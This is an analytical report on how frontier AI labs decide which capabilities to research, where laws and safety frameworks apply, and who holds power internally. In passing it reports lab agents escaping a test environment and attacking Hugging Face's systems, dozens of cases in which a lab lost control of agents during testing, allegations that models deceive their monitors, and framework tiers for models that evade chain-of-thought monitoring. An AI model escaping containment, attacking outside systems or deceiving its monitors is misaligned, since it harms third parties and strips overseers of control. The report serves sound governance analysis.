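# Choosing Which Capabilities to Research as a Safety Decision Inside AI Labs

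## What a research priority is and where outside rules stop

Frontier AI labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their researchers have more ideas than the labs have the staff, computing power and time to pursue. A research priority is a lab's decision to give those resources to one line of research rather than another. For example, a lab might spend a year developing models that work for days without supervision, or models whose reasoning people can check.

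Capabilities differ in how much harm they make possible and how well people know how to contain them, so the order in which they arrive matters. Philosophers and policy researchers use the term "differential development" for advancing technologies that reduce risk ahead of those that raise it, usually across a whole society or field of science. It is much less clear that one company can do the same with its own research budget, because it has competitors and because the same training run can produce both a safer capability and a more dangerous one.

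The laws that govern frontier AI, and most of the policies that labs publish about themselves, start to apply well after a lab has chosen which capabilities to research.

### From an idea to a product

One example is an AI system's ability to work on a software project for a whole working day without human direction, a modest case of what researchers call long-horizon autonomy. The steps below are simplified. Real labs run several of them at once and often return to earlier ones.

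A research priority starts as a proposal. A researcher notices that current models lose track of what they are doing on long tasks and thinks a new training method might fix this. A research lead decides whether to pursue the idea. At this point the lab has only a hunch that the method will work, and it loses almost nothing by dropping the idea. Labs drop ideas like this all the time, usually because another one looks more promising.

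The team then runs cheap experiments on small models and compares the results with a baseline. Most of these experiments disappoint, and the project ends there. If the results are good, the lab can still stop, but shelving the project does not erase what its researchers have learned.

Then the team asks for a share of the lab's computing power. Large training runs compete for the same chips, so approving this project takes chips away from another, possibly from safety research. If the lab refuses, the capability stays at the scale of small experiments.

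Once the lab has the computing power, it trains a full-sized model. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text and code from an enormous collection of both. Engineers choose the data and the size of the model, but they do not choose its abilities individually. For example, a model that learns to predict code well also learns to write some code. It is therefore hard to leave out one ability at this stage without removing data or canceling the training run.

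Reinforcement learning (RL) is a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and the lab targets capabilities much more deliberately here than in earlier training. For the day-long software project, engineers build RL environments, which are simulated task settings with tools and a grader. Each one has a code repository, a long assignment, and tests that determine whether the work succeeded. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that led to a reward. This is the last stage at which the lab can leave the capability largely undeveloped, by not building the environments or by keeping the assignments short.

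The decision to use reinforcement learning is also partly a decision about how well people can supervise the model, though the proposal may not mention this. Before they answer or act, many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, which overseers read for signs of misbehaviour. What the graders reward during training can change how much that reasoning reveals.

Internal deployment comes next, when the lab's own staff and systems use the model before any public release or without one. Engineers use it for real work, which may include developing the next model. The lab can still restrict or withdraw the model, but the capability and the method for producing it already exist.

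Release is the last step, and the one outsiders see. A lab that withholds a finished model protects the public from some misuse. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company has held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model, while it works to meet its safety standards. This is a real restraint with a commercial cost, but it came after training, and OpenAI's researchers keep whatever they learned in making the model.

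The same post divides the process into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. The research stage consists of training, testing and using models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. So researchers choose what to train a model for before any review of whether it may advance.

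### Why the first choice is a safety decision

Late-stage reviewers check whether a model's safeguards are adequate for its capabilities. If the safeguards look adequate, the model moves on; if not, the team adds more or waits. Reviewers rarely ask whether the lab should have pursued a capability in the first place, because by then it exists and the money is spent. The people who approved the original proposal determined what the safeguards would have to handle, and they may have done so in a meeting about benchmark scores.

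OpenAI states in the change log of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. This suggests a reasonable objection to treating the choice of which capabilities to research as a safety decision. If engineers can always build a matching safeguard, the choice matters little for safety, and a lab may as well research whatever is most useful and add safeguards afterwards.

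For many capabilities, it seems reasonable to plan on adding safeguards later. A model that knows more chemistry can also learn to refuse dangerous chemistry requests. But OpenAI's framework also lists capabilities that may need watching because further progress in them could weaken the safeguards against other risks. These include long-range autonomy and the ability to undermine safeguards, for instance by deceiving or colluding with the systems that oversee the model. A lab that researches these capabilities and plans to add protection later is counting on tools that the research itself may weaken.

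Models can also cause harm before they are released. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 and a more capable model it had not yet released. A review held just before release could not have prevented an attack by the unreleased model.

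### What the rules attach to

Four bodies of rules matter most for the largest labs. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces its text. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains each duty in it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. The labs also have frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability.

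The table lists what triggers duties under each. The Preparedness Framework serves as the example of the labs' own policies. The EU row relies partly on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how the company complies with SB 53 and the Code.

| | Trained model | Capability level | Internal use | Release | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ computing operations, RL included | Thresholds the developer sets for itself | Risk summary to the state, normally every three months | Public transparency report | Report in 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
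| RAISE Act | Same threshold, plus a link to New York | Developer's own framework, as in California | Risk summary within 30 days of each quarter's end | Public transparency report | Report in 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU Code | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Measurable risk tiers, at least one not yet reached | Updated report if integration into the firm's systems raises risk | Model report | Updated report after a serious incident |
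| Preparedness Framework | No computing threshold | Safeguards before release at "High", during development at "Critical" | Covers significant agents that only staff use | Covers every frontier model planned for release | Review of safeguards that seem to be failing |

The table has no column for research direction because none of the four sets of rules requires a developer to submit, justify or even record a choice between lines of research, but several provisions come close.

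SB 53 applies at the earliest when training starts. A company becomes a frontier developer once it begins training a model on which it has used, or intends to use, the stated amount of computing power. Small experiments use far less. In their findings, the legislators call for legislation to track the frontier of AI research, and they define catastrophic risk to include risk from a model's "development". But the law's duties concern models. A large developer must publish a framework and review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

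The clause that reaches furthest protects whistleblowers. According to the digest of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a covered employee may go to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A research programme is an activity, so an employee could in principle report a research decision before any dangerous model exists. In practice this would be difficult, because the statute defines catastrophic risk as foreseeable and material harm involving a frontier model, and a research proposal is far removed from such harm.

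SB 53 could also restrict research choices indirectly, because it requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If a lab wrote in its framework that it would not train models to reason in unreadable form, it would be legally required to keep that promise. But no lab has to make such a promise, and a lab that did could later delete it if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

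New York's law closely follows California's. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue (over $500 million a year for the heavier duties) and also includes development in its definition of catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states the legislature's intent that developers take "due care in their development and deployment" of frontier models, but this is a statement of purpose, and the enforceable duties concern documents, reports and incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and violations include a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. Illinois will add independent compliance audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

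The EU Code requires developers to look a little further ahead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests frontier models, quotes its Measure 4.1: developers must define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A signatory therefore has to describe a danger before its model poses it, but does not have to explain why it is developing models in that direction. Signatories should also describe certain changes in their model reports, such as a chain of thought becoming harder for monitors to read. A lab whose training method had that effect would have to describe the change to the regulator, but would not have needed anyone's permission to use the method.

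Several of the labs' frameworks go further than the statutes by including conditions for halting development. METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found that nine set capability thresholds and eight had halting conditions. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in February 2026 in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Automated AI research, which labs are also pursuing as a goal, is among the three dangers that the frameworks most often cover. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement at the ability to fully automate AI research, and requires the company to halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards.

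A threshold of this sort can stop work inside a lab well before a model is released. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity and paused activities involving the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Such a threshold takes effect once tests detect the capability or the company forecasts it for a model already on the way.

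OpenAI is unusually open about the limits of its legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May. The framework applies to covered models that the company has deployed externally, "and in some cases internally" where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. It treats readable reasoning as something to measure. A model reaches the second of three loss-of-control tiers when, among other things, it can evade monitoring of its chain of thought, and the third when such monitoring can no longer reliably detect an escape from human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and as written they identify a loss of visibility after it has happened. More recently, OpenAI reported in a November post that it evaluates monitorability, meaning how reliably an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during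 training, though no law obliges it to act on the result.

### California's attempt to reach internal priorities afterwards

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over some two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, neither based on a law written for AI: one for public nuisance, and one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

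Bonta blamed the attack on a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety and accountability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office said the harm was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The filing also accuses the company of having "developed, trained and evaluated" models that deceive their monitors, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California is asking a court to treat OpenAI's internal priorities as part of a legal wrong.

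These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI acknowledges the attack and has published reports about it, but disputes the state's framing. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) also reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri argued the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major lab has identified. Bonta's figure of 80 known incidents reflects OpenAI's own report to his office of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

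Even a complete win for the state would probably leave OpenAI free to choose which capabilities to research. Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and orders that, by Engadget's account, would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Those orders would govern how the company tests a dangerous model. A separate suit apparently asks for more. The Russian trade site Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, relaying the American outlet MediaPost, reports that Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX days earlier and asked for a pause in AI development. This account of the demand is second-hand, and a general pause would be much broader than a rule about which lines of research to pursue.

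### Why early choices are hard to write rules for

A legal duty is hard to apply to a proposed capability, because nobody can test the capability until it exists. Nobody can be sure how powerful it will be, or whether it will work at all, since most research ideas fail and some succeed in ways their inventors did not plan. A regulator who wanted to forbid a line of research would have to dispute a forecast with the lab's own experts, and would sometimes forbid something harmless or useful.

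Rule writers have mostly responded by choosing triggers that others can check. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and in doing so it must weigh whether outside parties could verify who and what is covered. Outsiders can verify computing power and revenue fairly well, but not a research lead's reasons for backing one project over another. OpenAI similarly includes a capability in the main part of its Preparedness Framework only if the company can measure it. Long-range autonomy is on a secondary list partly because OpenAI considered the threat models for it insufficiently mature.

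The second difficulty is that the evidence is inside the firm. Experiment results, requests for computing power and the arguments over them are private, and both state laws let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. A state can demand internal records, as Bonta's office did when it subpoenaed OpenAI in October, but only once it has grounds to investigate. Developers are also agreeing to give outsiders more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a November 2026 deal under which four outside organisations may see model checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training), source code, training data and internal discussions, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR's part covers alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI had already chosen to carry out.

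## Who inside a lab decides what gets researched

Someone inside OpenAI chose the reinforcement learning run that METR is set to examine, but outsiders can learn little from public rules about who it was.

A large project typically passes seven decision points on its way from a researcher's idea to the board. Titles differ between labs, and small projects go through only the first two.

### From the researcher to the board

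A researcher can start a small project almost at will, using chips the team already has, and can end it, often without telling anyone outside the team. This gives junior staff more influence over direction than their rank suggests, since executives can only approve projects that someone has thought of.

The team lead decides which ideas get several people and a few months. Leads hear about an idea within days and probably stop more projects than anyone above them. They are also the first people in a position to ask whether a method would make models harder to supervise, though the labs' published frameworks do not require them to.

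Whoever allocates computing power makes the next decision. In a 2025 podcast interview, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said that chief executive Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, then head of applications, settled the split between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research divided up the research share, and a small operations team moved chips from projects that were winding down to new ones. The operations team cannot start a line of research, but it can delay one. It learns of a project when the project outgrows its team's computing allowance.

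The chief scientist and research head choose among projects that are already competing for chips. At OpenAI in 2025, these were Jakub Pachocki, who set the research roadmap, and Mark Chen, who ran the research teams. Chen said in an interview that year that they reviewed and ranked a list of roughly 300 projects every month or two. This ranking is the step closest to a formal decision about research priorities, and it can turn a small experiment into a major programme or end it. Whether the ranking accounts for danger depends on the two people doing it.

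The chief executive can start or stop anything but hears of most projects only when they grow large enough to compete with products for chips or when someone raises an alarm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used this power on 30 November 2026, when he announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). He said the delay would grow if he was not satisfied with the safety work by January.

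The safety body usually gets involved after all of these people. At OpenAI it is the Safety Advisory Group, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or someone the chief executive has chosen. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. The Preparedness Framework says that leadership can also act without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

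The group can influence research in one way, by recommending longer-term changes or investments that upcoming models will need to keep the remaining risk acceptable. A bold chair could use this clause to argue that a capability should wait until its safeguards are ready. But the clause is written on the assumption that the upcoming models will be built, and the result would still be only a recommendation.

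OpenAI has since created a much faster way to halt work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes automated monitors that watch the company's most capable models during training and testing. When a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff well below the chief executive can therefore halt a training run in an afternoon, but only because the run has gone wrong, and the project can resume once they have fixed the problem.

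The board comes last. It doesn't initiate research, and it depends on management for most of what it knows. Its strongest power is to replace the chief executive, which OpenAI's board tried to do when it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back in his job within five days.

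### What four labs have put in writing

The table compares the formal arrangements at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It draws on OpenAI's two frameworks, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from before its February 2026 rewrite, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework. Labs revise these documents often, so the details may have changed.

| | Safety body | Final decision | Check above management | Safety body's first formal role |
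|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Board, through its Safety and Security Committee | When a model may reach a capability threshold |
| Anthropic | Responsible scaling officer | Chief executive and the officer together | Board, some of whose members the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects | When a training decision depends on a capability threshold |
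| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | Depends on which council reviews the case | Alphabet's board, which has no specific role in the framework | When a model nears a critical capability level |
| Meta | Reviewers from several disciplines | Senior leadership | Board, on which Mark Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes | When the company plans a frontier model |

None of these documents gives a safety body a vote on which capabilities the lab researches. The safety bodies judge models, or plans for models, against lists of dangerous capabilities. A proposal to make models work unsupervised for a week would reach them only when a particular model seemed likely to develop one of those capabilities.

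Anthropic's responsible scaling officer comes nearest to having such a vote. Under the pre-2026 policy, the officer's duties included approving relevant model training decisions, based on capability and safeguard assessments, and making sure the policy had enough resources. An officer who can refuse a training run has real power over research. The post has gone to senior scientists, including Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, who took it over in 2024. Kaplan knows early what the researchers are planning, which an outside reviewer would not, but the officer is supposed to check his own research programme.

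On paper, Meta's framework covers the earliest stage, since the company committed to considering possible threats while still planning a frontier model. But Meta sets its research direction outside that framework. When Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of the company's superintelligence lab in July 2025, he wrote that Zhao would set its research agenda, working directly with him and Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer. Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote, so the board cannot overrule him if he resists.

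Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet's Google, and executives outside the lab have the final say over its resources. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, moved the company's most computing-intensive model building into the division in 2024. DeepMind had earlier sought a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. The councils in DeepMind's safety framework can therefore review a model thoroughly without having any say in how Google allocates its chips.

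Board-level oversight of OpenAI has grown stronger since 2023, mainly over releases. Under terms that Delaware's Attorney General announced in October 2025, when the company restructured, the Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. It also oversees material changes to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which can be proposed by the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety and preparedness, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel, among others. OpenAI has set out no comparable process for changes to its research roadmap, although the roadmap largely determines which rules the company will need.

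Two recent steps move safety review closer to the choice of research. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called a full safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that the work is acceptably safe) an aspiration for now. Anthropic's review comes one stage earlier. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is assessing the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before it uses them in training, so a new training method can be stopped while it is still a set of experiments. Mathur does not identify who makes the assessments or who, if anyone, can reject a method. This matters because the check is weak if the team that invented a method also assesses it.

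Anthropic also gained public shareholders when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. They do not choose research projects, but they can vote and sell their shares. The company's main protection against them is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, which Anthropic designed to elect a majority of the board over time. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large.

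A Reuters report in The Straits Times infers investor pressure from the 14-day wait, because Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. Amodei said that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that the period may lengthen. The chief executive of a private company facing the same competition might also have chosen 14 days.

### Computing power as the test of authority

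Control over computing power is a better guide to who decides what gets researched than the organisation chart. Someone who redirects chips has prevailed over the team that loses them, whereas a lab can give out impressive titles without taking anything from anyone.

The test also shows where the important decisions happen. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and the rest on running models for users. The final training runs of released models, such as GPT-4.5, accounted for only a minority of the $5 billion. Most of it paid for experimental runs to test ideas and for models that were never released.

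Epoch reconstructed the estimate from press reports of OpenAI's spending and guesses about the size of particular runs. The estimate is two years old and does not separate safety experiments from capability experiments. But the gap between spending on experiments and on final runs is wide enough to remain even if the estimate has sizeable errors. OpenAI therefore spent much more on the work in which it chose its direction than on finished models, to which the safety rules apply.

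The share of computing power a lab gives to safety can also be a misleading measure of its safety research. Some safety work needs many careful people but few chips, so a small share may be enough. The more serious problem is that a lab can count computing power it doesn't use for research. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (running of models) it monitors. The company could fairly count this as safety compute, but the monitoring exists because the models are dangerous enough to need watching, and it would take more computing power if OpenAI built more dangerous ones. A lab could therefore double its "safety compute" while doing less research into making models safer.

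How a lab shifts its resources under pressure reveals more about its priorities than its average allocation does. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused many research workloads and gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to its new, more secure systems. According to Mathur, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Those people had been building capabilities, so the transfers leave fewer staff for that work. Both accounts come from the companies, though, and neither shows how long the changes will last.

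### The Superalignment promise

The best-documented test of whether safety research can keep its computing power inside a lab took place at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. On 5 July 2023 the company announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the alignment work. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

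The promise was less precise than it sounded. "To date" limited it to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which would be only 2% of the company's total if that total grew tenfold over the four years. It was also unclear whether the team would have that fifth throughout the four years or whether the 20% would be spread across them, averaging 5% a year. OpenAI had not announced who would keep track of the compute.

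In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who also said the company had never made clear how it would calculate the share.

By then both leaders were leaving. Sutskever, who had joined the vote to dismiss Altman the previous November, announced his departure on 14 May. Leike resigned the same week and wrote in a series of posts on 17 May that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, and that safety had taken a back seat to products. He also wrote that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute." Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

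OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members into other research groups. Pachocki became chief scientist, and John Schulman, a co-founder, took charge of alignment research. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Schulman followed him in August.

A more charitable reading is that OpenAI meant to deliver most of the 20% later, when the automated researcher was ready to use it. ChatGPT's growth had left everyone at the company short of chips in 2023 and 2024, and more than three of the four years remained. But OpenAI closed the team before any later delivery could happen, and Leike's complaint was about work that needed chips at the time.

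The safety team could not get the chips it was promised, even though the promise was public and specified an amount. One of the team's leaders was the company's chief scientist, who on paper had more say over research than almost anyone. His authority had probably shrunk after the failed attempt to remove Altman. Still, if he could not get the chips, a safety body that can only make recommendations is unlikely to do better.

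The public learned of all this only because people talked. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees, with a few from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about risks. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that outsiders have no good way to tell whether a company is keeping its voluntary commitments, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Insiders Say They're Being Silenced About Danger*. OpenAI's Superalignment promise is a clear example of a commitment that outsiders could not check.

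No single body replaced the team. OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after Leike's posts, but the committee oversees research and does none itself. A smaller Mission Alignment team followed in September 2024 and lasted until early 2026. Since then OpenAI has presented alignment as part of ordinary model development. Its August 2026 post described applying its core alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning and improving its reward systems so they catch unsafe behaviour more often. This avoids the risk that model builders will ignore the findings of a separate team. But alignment researchers inside a product-facing training team have no budget of their own to defend, so outsiders have no separate figure to compare with what OpenAI promised.

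### What staff can change

Researchers influence a lab's direction most through what they agree to work on. Few people can run a frontier training project, and every lab is trying to hire them. A lead who cannot recruit anyone for a project cannot carry it out. This influence leaves almost no public trace, because a project that failed to attract staff looks to outsiders like one nobody proposed.

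Open refusal is rarer, and its clearest success at a large AI company was in 2018, when several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Some resigned over it, and Google let the contract lapse. Those employees could target a specific customer and a contract with an end date, but research on long-horizon autonomy has no such target because hundreds of people each contribute part of it, often for good reasons.

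Researchers get more attention when they resign. Mrinank Sharma, who headed safeguards research at Anthropic, quit in February 2026. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reported that he suggested in his letter that it was hard to make sure the organisation's principles guided its actions. Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly that September and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". His departure set off discussions among staff at several labs, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), and some employees urged top executives to pause development until safeguards caught up. Others organised a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Within days, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Coxon's resignation may have led them to make these statements sooner,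 but both men had warned of the dangers for years.

Each resignation also takes a critic out of the meetings where people choose projects. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026 and argued that new rules would not be enough without a change of culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with much of what Robinson said and added that people determined to get round a rule will find a way. Mowshowitz judges Anthropic more favourably than OpenAI, though he sees signs that Anthropic's safety culture is weakening. He bases this on conversations with staff that others cannot check.

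Objecting from inside a lab carries risks. In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and that he believed he was fired for these warnings. He said his managers told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the three addressed a letter to OpenAI's board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and an advisory council on the company's mission.

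OpenAI denied that the firings were related to safety concerns. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the research leaders also agreed with the researchers that keeping frontier models monitorable needs an industry-wide commitment. Balesni denied leaking company secrets. OpenAI gave no more specific reason for the firings, according to Chan's Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

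Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the public evidence who is right, but the dispute affects other staff either way. The three were arguing about whether models' reasoning stays readable, which is a question of research direction, and they say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. An employee who agrees with them has to weigh that before raising the subject.

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. By late November, some wanted to keep future models inside the labs, while others questioned whether to train new ones at all. Several employees at frontier companies felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers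 feared that profit would take priority over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed research more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and that it had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. Mills's sources are anonymous, and some work outside the two companies, so we can't tell from her report what share of the staff holds these views. Her report does show that staff are contesting the decision to train, though the people she describes say executives would make it.

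### Questions that show who decides

The questions below are about recent events at a particular lab, which reveal more than its policies do about who sets its research priorities.

- Who can move a large block of chips from one project to another within a week, and whose permission do they need? If a head of safety has to ask the research head, then the research head decides how much safety research the lab does.
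- Whose objection has ever stopped a project, and at what stage? A postponed release is a weaker example than a training method that the lab dropped while it still worked.
- Has the lab ever turned down a project because of what it would make possible, when everyone expected it to succeed?
- On what date did the safety body first hear of the largest project now running, and had the lab already given it chips by then?
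- What share of last quarter's computing power went to safety research, who counted it, and does the figure include the monitoring of other teams' models?
- After the last pause, who decided that work could start again? OpenAI lets several teams pause a run, and the person who can restart one over their objections has more power than any of them.
- Where is the last person who formally objected to a line of research working now?

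## Estimating whether a research project widens or narrows the safety gap

Whoever approves a research project needs a way to judge how it will affect risk. The usual starting point is "differential technological development", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop people developing a technology with large commercial potential. People can still influence how quickly technologies arrive and in what order, so he recommended slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, he wanted vaccines and diagnostic tests to come before new biological weapons. He considered work that helped attackers and defenders equally to be neutral, unless a responsible country did it.

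Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the idea to AI in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), arguing that progress on AI safety should outpace progress on AI capability. Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors turned it into a principle for governments and research funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). The paper recommends favouring technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, technologies that defend against it, and lower-risk substitutes, such as solar power for coal. Anyone applying the principle has to foresee what a technology will do and be able to change when it arrives. The paper concludes that both are sometimes possible.

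A lab controls timing better than a government does because it schedules its own projects. It can also build substitutes, such as a model that asks for approval at each major step instead of one that works alone for a week. It has more trouble predicting the effects of its research, because work done for one purpose tends to improve the same model in other ways. For example, a tool that finds mistakes in a model's work can also help train the model to make fewer of them.

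### The gap calculation

Suppose a lab could put capabilities and safeguards on one scale. Let C be the capability of its best model, and let S be the highest capability level for which the lab has shown its safeguards are adequate. The safety gap is C − S. A project that raises C by c and S by s changes the gap by c − s, so it narrows the gap only if s is larger than c.

The numbers in this example are invented. A lab starts with a gap of 4 and is considering two projects. A general pretraining project has c = 6 and s = 1, since a more capable model also follows safety instructions a little better. A monitoring project, which builds tools for spotting misbehaviour, has c = 0.5 and s = 3.

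| What the lab completes | Added to C | Added to S | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Monitoring | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Pretraining and one monitoring project | 6.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Pretraining and two monitoring projects | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Monitoring, if its c turns out to be 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

A research head could approve one monitoring project for every pretraining project and truthfully say the lab was funding both, while the gap grew from 4 to 6.5. The lab needs two monitoring projects to bring the gap back to 4.

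The last row of the table is hard to score because monitoring tools, which detect where an agent went wrong, are also valuable to anyone training agents. If the lab's reinforcement learning team uses the new tools to grade models, the monitoring project might add 3.5 to capability and would then widen the gap, even though the researchers who built the tools did nothing differently.

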